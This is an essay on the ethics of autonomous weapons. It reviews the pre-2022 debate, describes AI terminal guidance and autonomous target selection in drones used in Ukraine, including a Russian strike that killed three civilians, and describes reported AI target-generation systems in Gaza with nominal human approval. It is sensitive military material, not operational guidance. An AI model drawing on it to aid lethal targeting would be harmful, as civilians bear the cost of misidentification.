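# The ethics of autonomous weapons after Ukraine and Gaza

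## The debate before 2022 and the terms it used

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued since about 2007 over whether anyone may use such weapons. For most of that time they had in mind machines that armies did not yet own, or owned only in narrow forms such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza then supplied real cases. In Ukraine, drones began to finish attacks on their own when they lost the pilot's signal to jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation. In Gaza, according to press reports, software produced lists of people and buildings to strike. Such software is called a decision-support system. It analyses data and recommends targets or attacks to a human, who formally decides.

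Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made one of the debate's earliest philosophical arguments. In April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a preemptive ban, meaning one that states adopt before the weapon is in general use. Heyns (2013), the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked states to impose national moratoria in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. As Article 36 noted at the time in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the debate on that request on 30 May 2013 was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. By the end of the year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, had agreed to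 discuss the subject too.

### The steps of an attack

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an attack as a sequence of actions that ends with a strike on the intended target. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. To attack an enemy battery in a wood, for example, somebody or something has to notice it, identify it as artillery rather than farm machinery, select it for attack, authorise the attack, fire, and check what the shells hit. Armies divide the chain in various ways, but these six steps are enough to show where both technologies fit.

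| Step | What it involves | With an autonomous weapon | With a decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Noticing a person, vehicle or building | The weapon's sensors | Software and analysts, from collected data |
| Identify | Working out what it is | The weapon | Software and analysts |
| Select | Picking it out for attack | The weapon | Software recommends |
| Approve | Authorising the attack | A commander, in advance, by activating the weapon | A human, after the recommendation |
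| Strike | Firing | The weapon | Any weapon, crewed or not |
| Assess | Checking the result | People or software | People or software |

In the early steps of the right-hand column, called target generation, analysts, software or both list people, buildings or objects as candidates for attack.

With an autonomous weapon, humans make their decision earlier, before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack only enemy tanks. Its users can be confident that it will attack only those tanks, but they cannot predict which one, where or when.

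### The American definition and the three loops

The most widely used definition comes from the US military. The Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version, reproduced by DefenseScoop (2023), omits the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the omission but treated the definition as otherwise unchanged. The 2023 wording was still in force in July 2026, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, although the White House had by then ordered a review within 90 days.

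The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, observes that no agreed international definition exists and that the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Because the definition does not depend on the weapon's sophistication, an old and fairly simple weapon can qualify. Just Security suggests that the Israeli Harpy, a drone used against radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably does.

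The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which matters at least as much for the later debate. These are meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise selected targets and time the shot. It may also use terminal guidance, onboard software that steers it through the last stretch of flight to a target a human has picked. The Department of Defense defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, so a machine can do nearly all the work that leads up to that determination and the system is still semi-autonomous, provided a person makes it. An unmanned semi-autonomous system must be designed so that, if it loses communications, it does not go on to attack targets that no authorised operator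 had selected. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, but most lethal uses needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. There was an exception for supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack and do not select humans as targets.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about loops. A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until a person authorises it. The British Taranis, a prototype combat drone that Heyns describes, could find enemies by itself but needed authorisation from mission command to engage them. A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks unless a supervisor overrides it, and out of the loop when no operator takes part after activation. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems.

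Heyns doubted that a supervisor's power to override a machine would always matter much. Machines may decide in nanoseconds, on information that the supervisor has no practical way to examine, leaving the supervisor "de facto out of the loop". The same doubt applies to people who must approve an action beforehand. Nominal approval is sign-off that is too quick or too poorly informed to be likely to change the outcome. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Campaigners and diplomats have responded by demanding meaningful human control, under which humans keep enough understanding of an attack, and enough influence over it, to be answerable for it. It remains unsettled how much understanding and influence is enough, and how much judgment the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires.

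Sparrow expected human approval to solve the problem only temporarily. He argued that combat was getting faster, that an enemy would attack the communications link first, and that a force whose weapons did not need the link would beat one that relied on it.

### The rules the arguments appeal to

Moral thinking about war has long separated jus ad bellum, the rules on when war may be fought, from jus in bello, the rules on how it may be fought. The two are judged separately, so a country that is right to defend itself can still commit war crimes. Leveringhaus notes that the earlier debate on autonomous weapons was mostly about jus in bello. The main exception was the worry that leaders who risk no soldiers of their own will go to war more easily.

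The debate relied mainly on two rules of jus in bello, distinction and proportionality. Distinction, which some authors call discrimination, means that soldiers may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. Proportionality means that the expected incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the expected military gain. Under these rules, an air force may sometimes bomb a munitions factory even if it foresees that people living nearby will die, but it may not bomb those people to frighten their government into surrender. There is no fixed ratio for weighing civilian harm against military gain, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have judged with the information available before the attack.

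Combatants are no longer lawful targets once they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Some philosophers reject the idea that whether someone may be killed depends only on whether they wear a uniform. They ask whether the particular person is liable to attack, meaning that through their own conduct or role they have lost the right not to be attacked.

### Four objections

Sparrow built the responsibility objection on an imagined war crime, in which an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither a malfunction nor a confused order caused the attack; the machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that no one can justly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and they can neither predict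 nor control a machine that learns from experience. Punishing the commander would be unfair because the commander's order did not determine what the machine did. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to be in control but cannot fully answer for what he does. On this view, a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so using the weapon wrongs either its victims or the officer who takes the blame.

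This argument needs a stronger kind of autonomy than the Pentagon's definition does. Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 raised no special problem of responsibility and were comparable to long-range artillery that may miss. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens credit Andreas Matthias with the term "responsibility gap", which means a situation in which a machine causes a wrong and no human can fairly answer for it. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque.

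The dignity objection is that letting a machine decide whom to kill would be wrong in principle, even if machines obeyed every rule and saved lives on average. Heyns held that a human being somewhere must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the weight of each life lost, whether enemy soldier or civilian. A version from 2016 starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person, as one human being relating to another. On this view, such a relation may still exist between the victim and the officer who launches the weapon, much as it may with a cruise missile. But sending a robot to kill is still wrong because it expresses disrespect, given how most people understand the act. An act can be wrong for this reason without causing suffering, as with mutilating a corpse, which is a war crime.

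Another objection concerns moral judgment. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules a machine could follow, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper written against them, restates both claims. If the first claim is true, programmers should expect a machine to make mistakes in cases they did not foresee. The second applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes, because it still does not hold its fire out of concern for the person in front of it.

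A simpler objection is that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. A sensor may reliably detect a human shape without establishing whether the person is a lawful target. Heyns mentions a civilian holding a large piece of metal, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Guerrilla fighters often wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct, read in context. Leveringhaus still thought in 2022 that this problem ruled out programming a weapon to kill people, though tanks, missiles and submarines were easier to recognise. Better engineering could weaken this objection more than the other three, at least where it rests on poor sensors and recognition.

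### The defence from human failure

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, started from soldiers' misconduct. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

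Arkin argued that a robot need not share the causes of this behaviour. It does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when a target's identity is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier would shoot. Designers can leave out fear and rage, as well as "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new information to existing beliefs. Arkin lists this habit as a likely factor when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Future robots might have better sensors than people and combine more information faster. In mixed units, they could report crimes by human soldiers, and their presence alone might prevent some.

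Arkin believed that a robot could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers and so spare civilians, though he did not think it would ever be perfectly ethical. The same paper lists unsolved problems, including how to tell combatants from non-combatants and how to make clear who is responsible for what the machine does, both of which critics also raised. Arkin said it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

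### One machine that selects and fires

Both sides had much the same kind of weapon in mind. The Department of Defense defined it as one that can "select and engage targets". Sparrow wrote that what sets these weapons apart is "the capacity to choose their own targets". Leveringhaus first required that the system be a weapon, "specifically designed in order to" inflict harm on another party. A program that ranks names and gives the list to an officer does not meet that requirement. It also falls outside the department's definition, because a human decides what to engage and a separate weapon engages it. The department's directive listed recommending targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

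Policy talks focused on autonomous weapons for about a decade. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), they widened in 2023 to include other military uses of AI, such as targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. In 2025, SIPRI published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, which compares the two technologies across the phases of targeting.

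The earlier literature touched on the issue. In 2007, Sparrow devoted a paragraph to fighter pilots whose cockpit software would sort radar and other sensor data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot would decide whether to fire but would rely crucially on the software. Sparrow asked whether the pilot could still be held responsible if the icons were wrong, and called the question crucial, but then returned to discussing robots.

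## What AI does in the drones used in Ukraine

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small quadcopter that carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies the drone into the target from a distance. Ukraine's factories can build more than 8 million FPVs a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The council credits FPVs with 60 per cent of Russian losses. Any AI on these drones mostly does narrow jobs, such as keeping a vehicle in the centre of the picture. Some newer drones apparently use AI for much more, and one of these, a Russian model, killed three civilians on 6 July 2026.

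### Why jamming pushed both armies towards onboard software

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives commands the same way. Many larger drones also need satellite signals to work out where they are. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the pilot loses the picture and the drone drifts or falls. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that by late 2025 jamming was everywhere along the front, and that large numbers of drones on both sides fell before reaching a target. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), inexpensive jammers had been one of the war's equalisers, because they let defenders stop a drone without firing a far more expensive interceptor.

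The radio link between pilot and drone is most likely to fail at the end of the flight, when steering matters most. Armies put jammers near the things they want to protect, and a drone diving towards the ground often drops out of its pilot's line of sight. Engineers therefore had a strong reason to automate this part of the flight. A camera and a small computer on board can follow a vehicle without relying on an outside signal that could be jammed.

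Russian and Ukrainian drones gained machine vision, software that interprets camera images, at about the same time. Russian makers introduced it with the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with it in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Besides jamming, a shortage of soldiers pushed Ukraine toward AI. It has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders want to take them off the front line. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes replacing soldiers with machines as the Ukrainian military's central goal. Skilled drone pilots are also scarce,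 and Russian forces target them. With software to help, a new operator can learn the job in half an hour to a day.

Ukrainian usage tends not to distinguish between removing soldiers from the battlefield and removing them from decisions. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the machines by remote control.

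### One attack, step by step

Pavlov and Hunder spoke to a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who had recently hit what appeared to be a Russian tank after a flight of 20 kilometres. Mex said that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it". An attack of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies towards the area, searches the video, sees a vehicle and judges that it is an enemy tank.
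2. The pilot puts a marker on the vehicle and locks it. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like.
3. The software finds the same patch in each new frame and steers the drone towards it.
4. The drone comes closer to a jammer, or sinks below the pilot's line of sight, and the link drops.
5. The drone keeps following the image until it hits the vehicle and explodes.

The pilot decided that the object was a tank, that it belonged to the enemy and that it was worth attacking now, which are the decisions the rules of war are concerned with. The software only had to find the marked object in the current frame. It does not need any category such as "tank" or "enemy" to do this, and it would follow a haystack or an ambulance just as well if the pilot marked one. In the American terms set out earlier, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, and it remains one if the link is lost, because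 the drone goes on to attack the same target a person had selected.

The pilot gives up the chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time the tank's crew may climb out with their hands up, or a civilian car may pull in beside it. The pilot can steer the drone away only while the link works. This is a real drawback, but not a new one, since an artillery crew cannot call back a shell either.

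According to Mex, the system on the drone also has a "memory bank" trained on objects such as motorcycles and cars. If the pilot sets the mark from two or three kilometres away, when a car is only a speck, the software adjusts the mark to the car. This helps when the car is alone on the road, but if two vehicles are close together, the adjustment could determine which one the drone hits. A tracker might also lose a truck behind trees and pick up a different truck on the other side. In both cases the machine would in effect have chosen the target, although nobody designed it to do so and the pilot might never find out.

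The best-known figures on how well this works come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. It also reports that crews could often use one or two drones per target where they had needed eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since a crew would need on average five to ten drones to get one hit at the lower rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones. But the paper is based on interviews with manufacturers and the officials who buy from them, so the figures are their estimates, and the manufacturers have an obvious interest in the higher number. CSIS adds that the precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".

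A success rate also doesn't measure whether the pilot marked the right target. If the pilot marks the wrong one, terminal guidance that works perfectly will still steer the drone into it.

### Four levels of autonomy

AI can perform four distinct functions in these drones. Ukrainian companies sell many of these functions as standalone modules, each a small chip with software and sometimes a camera, so a drone may have one function and lack the others. The common labels "AI drone" and "autonomous drone" don't distinguish between the functions, though most of what matters morally depends on which ones a drone has.

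| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Works out the drone's position, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images | Where the drone goes and what it attacks |
| Terminal guidance | Follows the image of a marked object and steers into it | Which object to attack, and when |
| Recognition of target types | Points out shapes that resemble a tank, a truck or a person | Whether the software is right, and whether to attack |
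| Selection with no human | Searches an area, picks an object of a listed type and attacks it | In advance: the area, the list and the launch |

**Navigation without satellites** was common on both sides by 2026, especially in drones that fly far behind the front. Ukrainian drones match the terrain below them to stored images, both on short flights and on strikes deep inside Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (April 2026). Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has both drones and cruise missiles that can navigate this way. This function raises few new moral questions because a person has already set the destination, though a navigation error can still cause an explosion in the wrong street.

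**Terminal guidance** is the AI function that the two armies have used most widely against targets. Meduza, a Russian news outlet, noted in its report on the July 2026 strike that machine vision had until then been used at scale only for this last stage, after an operator had chosen the target. The share of drones that have it is harder to establish. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. By November 2025 it had rolled out dozens of systems, some of them in thousands of drones, which was a large increase but still a small part of an output measured in millions. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months until the summer of 2026, told Resilience Media that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones.

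**Recognition of target types** was spreading in 2026, mainly as an aid to pilots. The software draws attention to vehicles that a tired pilot might overlook, and it can lock on from further away. CSIS reported that the software's recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. In March 2026, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, from the Kyiv School of Economics' research arm, the KSE Institute, still described AI in Ukrainian systems as mainly human-in-the-loop.

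When Ukrainian forces tested AI-assisted drones on the battlefield, the software regularly missed things that sharp-eyed pilots could see, an officer in the country's drone forces told Euromaidan Press. Although the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields to train it on, the software "still misses quite a lot". A target only a few pixels wide is hard to detect, and good thermal cameras are expensive to put on a drone that will blow up. Snow can cause errors if the training data included too little of it. The enemy can also change how targets look. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields, Russian crews repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so they would no longer match the images stored on a drone.

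Manufacturers are more optimistic. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model could identify Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, and expected the next version to equal the very best pilots. In the demonstration, the screen showed a percentage above each vehicle, higher for those in the foreground. These percentages are the model's confidence scores. They do not measure how often the model is right, or how often it gives a high score to something that is not a target, such as a farmer's tractor. The rate of these false identifications matters most for the rule of distinction, because an army that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill the driver, which is worse than missing a chance to hit a tank.

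Automation has gone further in air defence because the target is usually another drone. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, with 95 per cent of the process from launch to destruction automated. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) suggests that the other 5 per cent included a single click by the operator. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because that click could be the whole decision to attack or a nominal approval that changes nothing.

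**Target selection with no human** was rare in 2026, and experts disagreed over whether it existed. Euromaidan Press concluded in April, after more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet". Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". But in the same article, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. The same month, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* described a Russian drone, the V2U, that seemed to be fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found computers powerful enough to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator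 would need. In combat, V2Us had flown in areas of heavy jamming, picked targets independently and coordinated in groups using visual markings.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides apply different standards. The developers who said that no such weapon existed mostly meant that nobody could make one reliable in large numbers. Jack, another programmer with the National Guard, said that a system which searches, identifies, decides and engages without supervision was "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". CSIS inferred from wreckage and behaviour that some drones were doing these things, whether well or badly. An army can use such a weapon long before it is reliable, and an unreliable one is more dangerous to the people below.

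### Why fibre-optic cable reduced the need for autonomy

Fibre-optic drones also avoid jamming, and they leave the pilot with more control than drones with terminal guidance do. The drone trails a thin glass cable that carries the video and the commands. Radio noise does not affect the cable, and the drone emits no radio signal for enemy receivers to detect. The pilot sees the target up to the moment of impact and can turn the drone away in the last second.

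Both armies quickly adopted fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had delivered 92 per cent as many in under four months as in all of 2025. Russian developers were fitting cable to cheaper drones and trying to increase production. They had also reportedly introduced fibre-optic FPVs that relay signals to other drones, which the Institute for the Study of War said could extend the reach of Russia's tactical drones to 60 kilometres.

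Jamming alone does not force an army to let machines select targets. Near the front, where distances are short enough, controlling drones by cable has removed much of the urgency to do so. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can go, and the price of key components has swung sharply. Each drone also needs a pilot, who has to work within reach of enemy drones. Walrus pointed out that with autonomous weapons one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, which matters to an army that is short of people. The case for full autonomy now rests less on jamming than on manpower and range, and it is strongest for strikes on distant cities and bases.

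### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A report published on 10 June 2026 described a test that Ukrainian forces had reportedly carried out about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's retelling, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones switched to what the report calls "Terminator mode". They reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no human input into the final decision to attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to.

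If the account is accurate, these drones were autonomous weapons under any of the definitions in use. Mex lost contact with the drone after choosing a tank, whereas the drones near Chasiv Yar lost contact before they began searching for targets, so no operator could have known which soldiers they would attack. People still chose the place and time, trained or bought the recognition software, and switched the mode on. Such a test is also less likely to harm civilians on a stretch of front where everyone who moves is probably a soldier than in a city, but the drones could still have attacked soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

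On this account, the pilots had no part in the decision that day because the drones cut the link by design, not because of jamming. Jamming may still have been the reason for building such a mode. Small Wars Journal also notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which is one reason the test is so hard to confirm or refute.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The better-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew into the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in a group of about six. It hit a wall near a gas station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

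In August, Kramer's *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* described how the drone had worked. Ukrainian investigators had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six was transmitting radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs of two other drones recovered in the city, and said it does not sell the product in Russia but resellers offer it widely. The module's memory was not encrypted. Officials said it held images of the terrain, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object, including propane tanks, the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

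The investigators reconstructed the flight from this evidence. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and it navigated there by camera. Near the station, the software chose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded short of its target. It is unclear how far Ukrainian officials' reading of the wreckage can be trusted, but their account is specific and consistent with the hardware.

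On that account, people chose the city, the gas station and the type of object to look for, and the software selected a target from the objects at the station. Local air defence officials said that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects, such as pumps and tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centres. If so, much of what was wrong with the attack was decided when somebody entered the destination, and a human pilot with the same orders would have attacked the same station. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad flying, and nothing suggests that the software mistook a student for a propane tank. But nobody was able to see three people near the wall and break off the attack, though the Russian crew might not have wanted to.

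It is unclear whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. A person selected the gas station and the software aimed at a propane tank there, so the answer depends on which of the two was the target. The American definition does not specify how precisely a target must be described, and its semi-autonomous category allows an operator to select a specific group of targets, which might cover "the tanks at this station". Kramer quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, as saying "Machines are making decisions to strike", and Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, as calling the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions fit the evidence, because the software made the final choice, but from a short list that people had written and in a place they had picked.

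Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians, though Russia had used such drones earlier. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that V2Us had attacked gas stations in Kharkiv the same month. Gas stations stand still and look much alike, which may make them convenient for testing recognition software. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov judged in September that Russia was ahead of Ukraine in AI-powered drones, and he expected that Shaheds would eventually use AI to identify targets too.

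The trials seem to have grown since. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian drones can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100, but the drones that struck Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Drones are more effective at night, but Luzghin argues that Russia flew these by day partly to calibrate their optical guidance. He also argues that Russia uses videos posted by residents to check what the drones hit.

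### Ukraine's rule and Ukraine's tests

Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and engage targets without a human. It has backed UN resolutions on the role of humans in the use of force, and according to Small Wars Journal it prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that prohibition would outlaw terminal guidance, which works in that stage and which Ukraine has put into thousands of drones. Pavlov and Hunder report that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike, which fits the practice better. A drone that follows the image its pilot locked onto complies with this version of the rule even after it loses its link to the pilot.

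The rule has little basis in law. CSIS found in 2025 that neither legislation nor policy in Ukraine formally defined an autonomous weapons system. Officials told CSIS they wanted as much autonomy as would help on the battlefield, with humans making only the decision to engage. They presented that human decision as a firm requirement, at least for the time being. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

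Fedorov had by then disclosed that Ukraine was already testing a drone that went beyond the rule. In an interview on 30 July 2026, shortly after Zelenskyy had dismissed him, he said the drone chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. When Meduza covered the subject in August, nobody had reported any deaths from those strikes. Fedorov's general argument for robots was that they keep Ukrainian soldiers alive. Whether that argument allows a country defending itself to go further than others depends as much on the country's cause as on the drones it uses.

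A government can test a weapon without fielding it, so Fedorov's statement is compatible with the first half of the official position. It is much harder to reconcile with the principle that a human must make any decision to strike, because these tests were strikes. Kyiv could reply that the officer who launched the drone towards a Russian base made that decision, but the principle would then permit every autonomous weapon, since someone launches each of them.

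## What has been reported about AI target generation in Gaza

Reporters have described software that generates targets in Gaza, but officers approve the strikes and aircrews drop the bombs. The dispute is over how much the officers checked before approving them.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. Israel responded with one of the deadliest bombing campaigns of this century. Much of what the public knows about the target-generation software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war.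 These sources are anonymous, and the Israeli military rejects their central claims.

### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures that the army says militants use. Israel's military first used it in operations in 2021, according to *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based targets division produced 100 new targets a day in that year's operation, whereas the army had at times found 50 in a year. Another system, Fire Factory, was first used in combat the same year and helped plan the air strikes, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute.

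According to +972's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Where's Daddy? tracks people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The tracking apparently relies on their phones.

In practice, the division between buildings and people was less clear. In November 2023, +972's sources said that the Gospel also recommended strikes on private homes where suspected militants lived. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., New York Times, 2024), based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes the Gospel as one of several systems that cross-referenced phone calls, satellite images and phone signals. It reports that intelligence units used such systems in different ways to locate militants. Officers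 in different units may therefore have seen quite different processes.

All three are decision-support systems. +972 Magazine's April 2024 follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

### From a phone to a bombed house

Suppose a junior Hamas fighter gives his phone to his older brother, a shopkeeper who belongs to no armed group. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 that phones passed on in this way caused most of the system's mistakes.

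A human decision puts the shopkeeper at risk before any software runs. In earlier wars, the sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers spent a long time on each one, cross-checking the evidence of his rank and finding out where he lived. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing such a target. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far more than officers could research individually. The army had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so it turned to software to find them.

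Lavender then scores the shopkeeper. Military data scientists trained it on records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to identify features those people share. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book, without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The shopkeeper gets a high score because his phone comes with his brother's call history.

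People influence the score by choosing the training examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on these employees' data will tend to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways.

People also decide how high a score makes someone a target. B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when the officers ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. The people who met the lower threshold at times included police officers and civil defence workers.

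The shopkeeper's name now goes to an officer. The sources said that for suspected junior militants, the only identity check required was confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and could tell a male voice from a female one in a moment. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which describes nominal approval well. An officer making this check would have caught the mistake if the fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

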